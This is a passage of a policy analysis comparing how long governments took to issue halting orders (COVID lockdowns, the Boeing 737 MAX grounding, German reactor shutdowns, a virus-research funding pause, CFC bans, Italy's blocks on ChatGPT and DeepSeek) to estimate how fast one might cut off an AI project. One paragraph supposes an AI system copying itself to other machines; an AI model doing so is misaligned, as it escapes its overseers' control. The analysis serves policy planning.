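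Taiwan and South Korea are censored cases because neither had issued a national stay-at-home order by the end of 2020, but both acted quickly. Taiwanese inspectors were boarding flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the government opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before it found its first case. After MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests in an emergency. They approved the first one for COVID-19 on 4 February 2020. Both governments issued drastic orders, but these applied mainly to travellers, infected people and their contacts, and much less to the population as a whole.

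Italy widened its order in steps. On 23 February the government sealed off 11 towns with about 50,000 people, on 8 March it restricted Lombardy and other northern provinces with about 16 million, and a day later it extended the restrictions to the whole country. On 11 September 2001 American aviation officials also widened their orders in steps, but within an hour rather than over two weeks.

New Zealand is the only country in the table whose order came before its first death. When the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced it on 23 March, the country had 102 known cases, and she remarked that Italy had once had 102 as well. But in August 2020 the High Court ruled that the instruction to stay at home had been justified but unlawful for its first nine days, until the health authorities issued a proper order on 3 April. Measured to that order, New Zealand took 94 days and was the slowest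 of the four.

### The United States acted first against foreigners

President Trump signed the American travel restriction the day after the WHO's declaration, and it took effect on 2 February. The first state-wide stay-at-home order came 48 days after he signed. The same government, with the same advisers and much the same information, therefore moved quickly on one measure and slowly on the other.

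The law explains part of the difference. A 1952 immigration act lets a president bar foreigners by proclamation if he finds that their entry would harm the country. States hold most public health powers inside the country, so no federal official could simply order Americans to stay at home. Restricting travel was also easier politically, because most of the people affected were foreigners who could not vote, and several airlines had already suspended their flights to China.

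Evidence was scarcer at home, too. The test kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent to state laboratories in early February were faulty, and until 29 February federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests. With so little testing, the count of known cases stayed low, and officials who wanted to wait could cite it. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC scientist, told reporters that spread within the country was a matter of time and might severely disrupt daily life. Share prices fell, and the president was furious. He declared a national emergency on 13 March and issued voluntary guidelines on 16 March. The same day, counties around San Francisco ordered nearly seven million people to stay at home.

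The travel restriction was also less drastic than it sounded. It exempted citizens, permanent residents and their close relatives, and tens of thousands of people flew in from China after it began. It did not cover continental Europe until 13 March, and geneticists later traced most of New York's early outbreak to European travellers. The 31-day figure is a fair precedent for how fast Washington would cut off a foreign AI project, but the domestic delay is a better guide for a project that belongs to an American company.

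### What British advisers knew, week by week

The fullest account of a slow decision comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry under the former judge Heather Hallett. She heard 166 witnesses on core decision-making and judged the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late", according to the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). Most of the table below comes from her executive summary, which the local blog East Devon Watch reprinted in *Covid Inquiry* (2025). SAGE is the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, and COBR is its crisis committee.

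| Period | What advisers knew | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | The virus had left China and was causing more serious illness there than official figures showed. The UK had its first cases. | It treated the matter mainly as one for the health department. |
| February | In the reasonable worst case, up to 80 percent of the population would catch it. Test and trace could not cope with a pandemic. | Neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the mid-February school holiday. |
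| 2 to 8 March | The official count was 39 cases on 3 March, and everyone knew that it was too low. | Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired COBR for the first time on 2 March. An action plan followed on 3 March. |
| 9 to 15 March | By 13 March SAGE had concluded that there were several times more cases than it had estimated, and possibly thousands of new ones each day. | From 13 March it advised people with symptoms to isolate for seven days. |
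| 16 to 22 March | Modelling indicated that infections would overwhelm hospitals even with isolation and distancing. | It advised household quarantine and distancing on 16 March, and closed schools and hospitality businesses from 20 March. |
| 23 to 26 March | Cases were doubling every three to four days. London's intensive care units were on track to fill within ten days. | Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March, and it became law on 26 March. |

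Hallett's *Module 2 Report* calls February "a lost month". Officials had assured ministers that the country was well prepared, and Johnson was sceptical because earlier disease scares had come to little. The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports that Graham Medley, a modeller who advised SAGE, told the Inquiry that his colleagues' alarm about hospitals that month was well known, even though the formal minutes did not record it. A minister who read only the minutes would not have learned of this alarm, though Medley thought the civil servants who wrote them would have understood it.

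In the first half of March, the government's scientific advisers contributed to the delay. The government had adapted its pandemic influenza plan, which assumed that the government could slow the virus but not stop it. SAGE therefore advised against restrictions until infections were closer to their peak. Its members wanted to limit the social and economic damage, and the two most senior advisers, Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance, worried that the public would tire of the rules. Hallett found that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science.

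Two findings ended that strategy around 13 March. The epidemic was much further along than SAGE had believed, and SAGE's modelling showed that hospitals would run out of beds under the existing plan. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes a notepad with "WE ARE NOT READY" in capitals, from the weekend when Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, met him and a few staff to work out a new approach. The new estimates and the pictures from Italian hospitals changed officials' minds before any disaster had occurred in Britain, so the third of the five stages, accepting the warning, can end without a catastrophe at home.

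Whitty's evidence helps to explain why it took until then. He told a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that SAGE's sense of urgency was rising around 12 March, but that some parts of Downing Street felt it less than others. He thought a key point was that the reported numbers still looked small.

People who were there still dispute who caused the delay. According to the BBC, Cummings says the experts had advised ministers to do almost nothing, and he accuses the Inquiry of rewriting history. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, partly agrees. He had pressed for strong action from mid-January, and in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* he writes that SAGE did not convey the same urgency, to the despair of some of its members. The blog julesandjames (2023) reports that Vallance told a parliamentary committee SAGE had recommended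 a lockdown on 16 or 18 March, after correcting its estimate of how fast cases were doubling. It finds no such recommendation in the minutes, which date the corrected estimate to 23 March. If this is right, ministers received the most alarming number on the day they acted, and were less slow than they look.

The final steps were quick, with only three days between the broadcast and the regulations (World Socialist Web Site, 2025). Ministers used existing public health law, which Hallett says allowed rapid action but led to confusion and weaker scrutiny by Parliament. No government in the UK had planned for a compulsory lockdown, or for how to end one. For ten days after 16 March, ministers relied largely on advice, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* links confusion between advice and law to rules that the police sometimes could not enforce.

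### What waiting cost

If infections double every *d* days, after *t* days of waiting there are 2^(*t*/*d*) times as many. The table gives this multiplier for the range of doubling times that SAGE estimated on 23 March.

| Days of waiting | Doubling every 4 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 14 | 11 | 25 |
| 21 | 38 | 128 |

A small error in the doubling time greatly changes the estimated effect of a delay. Modellers at Imperial College London, in their widely influential report of 16 March, assumed that early infections doubled every five days. At that rate, infections multiply by about 7 during a two-week delay, compared with about 25 if they double every three days.

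The row for 21 days shows why a first death is such a late signal. The virus killed roughly one in a hundred of the people it infected, typically about three weeks after infection. One death therefore suggests about 100 infections three weeks earlier, which would have grown to about 3,800 to 12,800 by the day of the death. Empty hospital beds can be similarly misleading. If demand doubles every four days and will fill the beds set aside for an epidemic in ten days, more than four-fifths of those beds are empty today.

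The arithmetic assumes that nobody changes their behaviour, so it overstates the effect of a delay. Hallett accepted a majority view among her witnesses that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. She cited modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial, which suggested that a lockdown on 16 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) modelled American counties and found that acting a week earlier would have prevented about half of the deaths up to early May. In both models a week's delay roughly doubled the deaths, whereas the table gives a factor of 3.4 to 5. Some people were probably staying at home before anyone told them to, and outbreaks inside hospitals and care homes would have continued under any lockdown.

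The British figure has drawn a lot of criticism, and some of it is justified. In his letter *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objects to the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" what would have happened. He had also asked Ferguson what the model compared. It had moved both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, whereas readers of the summary would think that only the lockdown had moved. Introducing the lockdown on 16 March without earlier voluntary measures would presumably have saved fewer people. Replying for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives. Humpherson had not challenged the Inquiry's conclusions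 on timing.

Others reject the exercise more broadly. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Woolhouse accepts that the lockdown came late, but calls the 23,000 figure contentious because nobody can check a counterfactual. A writer at UnHerd (2025) complains that the Inquiry ignored studies in which the costs of lockdown far exceeded the benefits. That is an objection to locking down at all, so it would apply equally to a lockdown on 16 March.

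The count of deaths also stops on 1 July 2020. spiked's *The Covid inquiry is pushing pro-lockdown myths* (2023) uses the Czech Republic as a counterexample. The country locked down on 16 March with a handful of cases and had a mild spring, but the virus returned in October and eventually just over 43,000 deaths were recorded. This is compatible with early action having saved lives that spring, and it shows that a government can waste the time an early order gives it.

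Hallett also thinks that the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the advisory measures of 16 March had come earlier. This counterfactual has received less attention than her other one, but it matters more for anyone designing a response. Woolhouse, who dislikes lockdowns, agrees that earlier action can be milder. The Inquiry's summary includes no model estimate of this effect, and the evidence from that autumn is mixed. Scotland used strict local measures early and avoided a nationwide lockdown that season, while Wales waited until 23 October and then had to order people to stay at home for two weeks. Both still faced a wave of infections at the end of the year.

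### Which governments moved sooner

Six countries are too few to explain why some governments acted earlier than others. *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger record, built by researchers at Oxford. They coded the policies of more than 180 countries for each day from 1 January 2020, in 19 areas such as school closures, limits on gatherings and travel controls. Nine of the indicators make up a stringency index from 0 to 100. Recommendations score lower than requirements, so users can separate advice from binding orders. The coders scored each country by its strictest region and flagged local rules, so the United States looks strict from the first orders around San Francisco.

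*Explaining the Homogeneous Diffusion of COVID-19 Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Across Heterogeneous Countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that close to 80 percent of the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, adopted measures such as school closures within about two weeks in March, although the epidemic had reached them at different times and with different force. The paper used event-history analysis, which estimates the chance each day that a government yet to act will do so. The number of nearby countries that had already adopted a measure predicted a government's timing better than its own cases and deaths did.

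This looks like copying, and officials had good reasons to copy, since a neighbour's order gives them a legal text, political cover and a rough idea of whether the public will obey. However, governments in the same region saw the same television pictures from Lombardy in the same week, and a regression cannot easily separate copying a neighbour from reacting to the same news. Copying also did not make every country equally fast, as the British lockdown came days after most of Europe's (Associated Press, 2025).

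Sebhatu and colleagues also found that the more strongly democratic countries in the group reacted more slowly but were more influenced by other countries' decisions. Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, found the same slowness among democracies in a wider range of countries, and attribute it to reluctance to suspend rights. These results depend on where the count starts. China locked down Wuhan 23 days after the notice of 31 December, faster than any democracy imposed its own lockdown. The delay would be longer if counted from when doctors first raised the alarm, and no data set records the warnings that local officials suppressed.

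Past experience also seems to have shortened the delay. *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2021) compared countries that had cases of SARS, a related virus, in 2003 with those that had none. People in the affected countries began searching online for information about the new disease sooner, and their governments introduced containment measures faster. But most of the places that suffered badly from SARS are close to China, so they had more reason to worry in January 2020 regardless of past experience. South Korea is a useful check because it had hardly any SARS cases. Its concrete preparations, such as the law on emergency test approval, came from MERS and would have saved time even if officials had forgotten that outbreak.

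### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several people who work on AI have compared its progress to the early pandemic. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, opens *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025) by recalling the weeks when politicians and journalists treated COVID-19 as a remote possibility although the trend was already clear. He thinks commentators make the same mistake when they judge AI by what current systems get wrong. *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), a hugely popular essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, asks readers to remember February 2020 and compares the present to the stage when warnings sounded overblown. Both men work in the industry they describe, and neither is writing about how quickly a government would issue an order.

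Their comparison does fit the British record in that low case numbers hid rapid growth. It also fits in ways they don't discuss. Britain stopped testing in the community in March because it had too few tests, so ministers lost sight of the spread just as it mattered most. Governments could lose sight of AI in the same way, since they rely mainly on the developers' own tests. Officials also turned to the plan they had, which was for influenza. The equivalent for AI might be a plan for ordinary cyberattacks, designed to deal with criminals who want money and can be arrested.

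AI capabilities have grown much more slowly than infections did. Schrittwieser relies on measurements by the research group METR, in which the length of task that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months. At that rate, task length grows by about 5 percent in two weeks, while a two-week delay multiplied infections by 11 or more. In the invented case of the memo and the payments network, the government took fourteen months to act. Task length would have quadrupled in that time, about as much as infections grew in one week in March 2020. If task length doubled in half the time, it would have grown sixteenfold over the fourteen months.

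This should not reassure anyone much, because the length of a task is not a measure of harm. With COVID-19, twice as many infections meant roughly twice as many deaths three weeks later, and every health minister could do that calculation. Nobody has a formula that converts a longer task into damage, and the damage could rise suddenly, for example when a developer finishes a new model or a system starts copying itself to other machines. Copies of software can multiply in hours. Officials would be arguing about what the graph means as well as how steep it is, which is likely to make the third stage longer than in 2020.

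Governments would also have fewer neighbours to copy. British ministers had seen Italy, Spain and France act before they did. Only a few countries have companies or laboratories that build the most capable AI systems, so the first government to order a supply cutoff would have no foreign order to adapt and no evidence from abroad of how one turned out. If copying did set the timing for most OECD members, Italy's delays are a better guide than theirs, because Italy had only China's example. Italy issued its national order 69 days after the first warning and 17 days after its first death.

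An AI cutoff would be easier in two other respects. A lockdown needs millions of people to comply and then takes weeks to bring down deaths, whereas a cloud company can suspend an account the same day. A lockdown also restricts a whole population's movement, while a cutoff mainly affects one project and its customers. The smaller total harm ought to make ministers less hesitant, but it would be concentrated on a few firms, which could go to court on the first day.

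## Halting a technology on disputed evidence: aircraft, reactors, viruses and CFCs

An order to stop an AI project would probably target a developer that says its system is safe and can pay scientists and lawyers to argue that it is. Governments have faced similar owners over an airliner, nuclear reactors, laboratory viruses and the CFCs in spray cans. They took from less than a day to more than thirteen years to decide.

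### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

About a week after the crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond if the controls on the tail moved by themselves, and it decided that Boeing would have to change the design. In an analysis of 3 December 2018, its engineers predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing did not fix MCAS, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The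 FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly, although it could have grounded the model in the United States.

The committee's staff call this gambling with the public's safety, but the estimate was less alarming at the time than it looks now, because it assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and fewer than 400 were in service by March 2019. If every aircraft carried the same risk, the analysis implied roughly one chance in 25 of another crash within a year. Its weak point was the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react, which would have been too long to save a real aircraft. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about this result.

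On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Times in the table start from that crash.

| Time after the second crash | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 hours | China's aviation regulator grounds the MAX. |
| 64 hours | The FAA says that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". |
| about 80 hours | Boeing shows the FAA new evidence from the crash site and the flight path. |
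| 85 hours | The FAA grounds the MAX. |

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 8 on very little evidence. Its regulator said the two accidents had "some degree of similarity" because both aircraft were newly delivered and crashed during take-off, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). The order was costly because Chinese airlines operated nearly 100 of the 387 aircraft in service. About 40 other countries had barred the model by the time the FAA grounded it, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*.

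The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that the agency had lacked data until the morning of 13 March, when Boeing called to show him the two aircraft's flight paths laid over each other. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, the only position in which MCAS could switch on. Bahrami walked to the acting administrator's office and said they needed to ground the fleet. Boeing publicly recommended grounding that day, so the FAA never had to overrule it.

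The wording of the FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), makes the agency's refusal the previous day to ground the planes harder to defend. The order cites the wreckage and "newly refined" satellite tracking, but concludes only that they warrant investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". China had reached that conclusion without either piece of evidence. The FAA acted under a short clause that lets its administrator issue immediately effective orders in an emergency, a power it had held throughout.

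Some of the FAA's engineers had wanted to ground the 737 MAX sooner. Wallace, reporting for CNN on a later review by the transportation department's inspector general, writes that staff at the office overseeing Boeing recommended grounding the aircraft while investigators worked, though other data suggested that the crashes were unrelated. One engineer's draft of 12 March put the risk at over 13 times the agency's guideline, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* adds that the engineers saw a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days, and that managers never reviewed the figure because they were waiting for detailed flight data. The estimate therefore had no official standing when the agency was deciding whether to ground the aircraft. AVweb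 points out that the stronger claim, that managers overrode the engineers, comes from news reports.

The United States therefore grounded the aircraft three and a half days after the second crash, 100 days after its own risk analysis and 135 days after the first crash. The FAA lifted the grounding 20 months later, in November 2020, when it published its review of the redesigned aircraft (FAA 2020), and required repairs to each one before it flew again. In November 2018 a Boeing official had told pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. During the grounding, engineers also found defects unrelated to MCAS, such as wiring set too close together in about a dozen places.

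### Germany's oldest reactors

The accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a three-month-old law that had extended the working lives of Germany's reactors. On 15 March she and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors for three months. An eighth was already idle. The formal orders had to come from the states, and on 18 March Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to stop its two reactors at Biblis. *Moratorium für Atomkraftwerk Biblis vom März 2011 war rechtswidrig* (Dorn, 2013) takes this date from the later court rulings.

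Nothing about the German reactors had changed that week. Merkel argued that an accident experts had thought nearly impossible had happened in a technically advanced country. The operators replied that their plants met the terms of their licences. In May the government's Reactor Safety Commission found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. Critics also questioned the timing, because Baden-Württemberg, a state with several reactors and a government led by Merkel's party, held an election on 27 March.

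The orders relied on a clause in the Atomic Energy Act that lets a state halt a plant when it presents a danger. The federal environment ministry considered a suspicion of danger sufficient. Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, objected that even a suspicion required a thorough assessment, and that nobody had done one for any of the seven reactors. It expected the orders to prove unlawful.

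In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful because the ministry had exceeded its discretion and had not given RWE a proper hearing, according to POWER. A federal court rejected the state's appeal. The ruling came too late to restore much, since the order had expired in June 2011. Wieland (2014) explains in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende* that RWE never restarted Biblis A, which lost its operating licence when a new phase-out law took effect that August. The government got what it wanted from an unlawful order because the order lasted only three months and the courts took 23 months to rule on it.

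Compensation depended on how quickly a company had sued. RWE complied with the order and challenged it in court. Another operator, EnBW, complied without suing and later asked for €261 million (Lang and Lang, *EnBW*, 2016). A court in Bonn dismissed the claim because the company had not sought an injunction at once, according to DW's *EnBW loses damages case over nuclear moratorium* (2016). An AI developer's lawyers could conclude from this that they should challenge a shutdown order immediately. The permanent phase-out cost the state more. In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay the operators about €2.4 billion to end their claims.

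Hesse made its decision seven days after Fukushima. The time from first warning is unclear, because nobody had given officials a specific new warning about those seven reactors. If the 1986 Chernobyl disaster counts as a warning, the delay was nearly 25 years, but that mostly reflects a long political argument about nuclear power.

### Bird flu and the funding pause

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. But the researchers argued that knowing which mutations to look for would help spot a dangerous natural strain early.

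In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity asked two journals to leave the methods out of two papers. The following month 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments like those in the papers, which became the year-long moratorium that Akst describes in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The moratorium was voluntary, so governments had still not ordered a halt. The advisory board changed its mind after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government had found a quicker way to intervene, telling Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, but it granted the licence within weeks.

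Washington issued no order until October 2014, after a series of accidents elsewhere prompted it to act. That June the CDC disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington, and the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. None of these accidents involved deliberately enhanced viruses, but they undermined the assurance that careful laboratories would contain one. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites them as the reason for the pause.

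The order, U.S. Government (2014), took effect immediately and stopped new federal money for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air. An agency head could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The order only asked scientists who already had federal grants, and laboratories that did not depend on them, to stop.

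This resembles a supply cutoff, except that the government itself was the supplier. Withholding its own money required no new law, and researchers had little to sue over because they had no right to future grants. A similar measure would affect a large AI developer much less, since it gets most of its money from customers and investors.

The decision to pause came about four months after the anthrax disclosure, and two years and ten months after the advisory board's warning. Officials planned to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but did not lift it until December 2017, more than three years after it began. They then began reviewing proposals case by case.

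### CFCs: action before anyone had measured the harm

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. The gases are too stable to break down near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light at the surface and more skin cancer.

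Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, and the industry called the hypothesis speculative. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences endorsed the chemistry but gave a wide range for the eventual damage, and suggested that regulators could wait up to two years for better measurements.

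Within weeks of the National Academy of Sciences' report, officials announced that they would phase out CFCs in most spray cans. They published a final rule in March 1978, and it took effect in stages from that October. The rule came three years and nine months after the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone, and no single event triggered it. Part of the delay was due to a lack of legal authority, because the Environmental Protection Agency could not restrict a chemical in this way until Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976.

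The ban was also fairly cheap. Other propellants cost less than CFCs, and many shoppers had already switched. The ban did not cover refrigeration and foam, for which no good substitute existed. Officials considered wider limits in 1980 but did not adopt them, and by the mid-1980s growth in the other uses had offset much of the reduction.

In May 1985 three British scientists, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. That was two years and four months after the report, and thirteen years and three months after the hypothesis. The treaty took effect fifteen months later, in January 1989.

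The negotiators were still acting on contested evidence. Some scientists attributed the hole to winds or the solar cycle, and the results from flights through it, which pointed firmly to chlorine, came out two weeks after the signing. The treaty scheduled regular reviews to allow for this uncertainty. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. By then DuPont had dropped its opposition and was preparing to sell substitutes.

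### How long the slow cases ran

The ozone story is one of the cases in *Late lessons from early warnings*, two collections that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 and 2013. Their contributors took hazards that turned out to be real, looked for the earliest credible warning of each and traced what governments did next. Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs.

| Hazard | Early warning | Main action | Delay |
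|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, a British factory inspector's report | 1999, UK ban | 101 years |
| Lead in petrol | 1925, US public health conference | 1996, end of sales for US road vehicles | 71 years |
| Mercury at Minamata, Japan | 1956, doctors report the disease | 1968, the factory stops discharging it | 12 years |
| Vinyl chloride | January 1974, a US company reports workers' cancers | April 1974, US emergency limit | about 10 weeks |

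The vinyl chloride case is included because manufacturers had withheld evidence of cancer in animals for more than a year before the workers' deaths came to light. The regulator acted quickly once it was told.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating a typical delay. The editors chose hazards whose warnings proved correct, and a collection about late lessons favours cases where action came late. It omits warnings that came to nothing and dangers that a regulator removed so quickly and completely that nobody now remembers them. The starting dates are also debatable. For example, counting from Britain's first asbestos regulations, in 1931, shortens the delay before the ban to 68 years.

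The 2013 volume answers part of this criticism. Its chapter on false alarms, by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and judged only four to be false alarms. One of the four was the 1976 US campaign to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The finding is evidence against the claim that precaution is usually wasted. It doesn't show how often warnings in general are wrong, because the 88 were cases in which somebody had already acted or campaigned loudly, and warnings that officials rightly ignored left few traces.

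The collections are good evidence that a profitable product can stay on sale for decades after a sound warning, especially when the harm takes years to appear. But we cannot tell from them how likely that is to happen after the next warning.

### Italy blocks two AI services

Data protection law has produced the fastest binding orders against AI services outside export control. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Besides citing the leak, it doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data and noted that the service did not check users' ages.

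OpenAI said it believed it complied with privacy law, but it blocked Italian users. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. The Garante published a list of conditions in April, and the service returned on the 28th, after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

The second order was quicker. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its app reached the top of download charts within a week. On 28 January the Garante asked the companies behind the app what personal data it collected and where the data was stored. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante blocked the processing of Italian users' data on 30 January, two days after asking. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models came one day after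 the report that prompted it.

European law let the Garante restrict processing provisionally, and its board could decide without a minister. It had to show only that the companies had not explained how they met existing duties, not that either system was dangerous. That makes Italy a better guide to how fast a specialist agency can act than to how fast a government would settle an argument about a model's abilities. Neither order covered the companies' chips or servers, and the Garante relied on others to carry out both. OpenAI carried out its order itself. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but its website stayed reachable for a time.

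### What shortened the delay

| Order | Time from first warning | Time from trigger event | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China grounds the 737 MAX | 133 days | 19 hours | Lifted after more than two years |
| US grounds the 737 MAX | 135 days | 3.5 days | Lifted after 20 months |
| Hesse shuts two reactors | no specific warning | 7 days | Expired, later ruled unlawful |
| US virus funding pause | 2 years 10 months | about 4 months | Lifted after 3 years 2 months |
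| US ban on CFC spray cans | 3 years 9 months | no trigger event | Permanent |
| Montreal Protocol | 13 years 3 months | 2 years 4 months | Tightened several times |
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | at most 4 months, from its launch | 10 days | Lifted after four weeks |
| Italy blocks DeepSeek | at most 10 days, from R1's release | 2 days, from the Garante's questions | Still in force months later |

The second crash did most to shorten the American delay in grounding the 737 MAX. After the first, officials could blame the pilots and the airline, and in February 2019 Bahrami and his colleagues told two members of Congress that it had been a "one-off". That explanation was hard to maintain after the second crash. The laboratory accidents of 2014 similarly shortened the delay over virus research, even though they were a different kind of accident, because they discredited a general claim about safety.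 An AI developer would probably describe a first incident as a fault in one test environment, and that defence would be hard to repeat after a second. But waiting for a second accident means accepting its damage, and the second MAX crash killed 157 people.

Foreign orders have a more mixed record of prompting other governments to act. When the FAA refused to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, it said no other authority had given it data that would justify doing so. It grounded the plane the next day on new evidence, but it was also embarrassed by standing almost alone, and we can't tell how much each mattered. China's order came too soon after the crash for any foreign example to explain it. South Korea suspended downloads of DeepSeek's app about two weeks after Italy's order, but no other European country followed Italy in blocking ChatGPT. After the United States banned CFC spray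 cans in 1978, the European Community, whose own companies made the gases, settled two years later for a 30 percent cut in that use. Governments seem to follow a foreign regulator more readily when they have no producer of their own to protect, which is a reason to doubt that a European or Asian order against an American AI company would make Washington act much sooner.

Every fast order relied on an existing power to suspend. The FAA, the Garante and the German states could act without asking a legislature, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency had to wait for a statute, and international controls on CFCs needed a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Even with that power, the FAA took 135 days to act. A power to suspend also has to cover the situation it is used for. Hesse used a clause meant for a danger at a particular plant to carry out a national change of policy, and it skipped the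 hearing that RWE was entitled to. German law lets an authority skip a hearing when delay would be dangerous, but Hesse had waited a week after Fukushima, and the judges did not accept that it had no time to hear the company.

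## Why officials wait, and when waiting is reasonable

The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on the day of the first crash, but it took 135 days to do so. Officials often have both a warning and the power to act on it, and still wait. Historians and political scientists have blamed a flood of irrelevant information, leaders' reluctance to believe bad news, and dangers that grow too slowly to force a decision. Officials themselves worry about ordering something expensive and turning out to be wrong. Sometimes that worry is justified, and simple arithmetic helps show when.

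### Signals and noise

Japan attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages since 1940, and in October 1941 they translated one asking the consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that such clues, which she called signals, stood out only in hindsight. At the time they were hidden among other reports, which she called noise, and many of those pointed to the Philippines, South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. Washington sent its Pacific commanders a war warning on 27 November, but the army's commander in Hawaii thought sabotage was the most likely danger. He parked his aircraft close together so that guards could protect them, which made them easy targets from the air.

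David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, objected in 1991 that no intercepted message had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. He thought a shortage of signals hurt the Americans more than the noise did.

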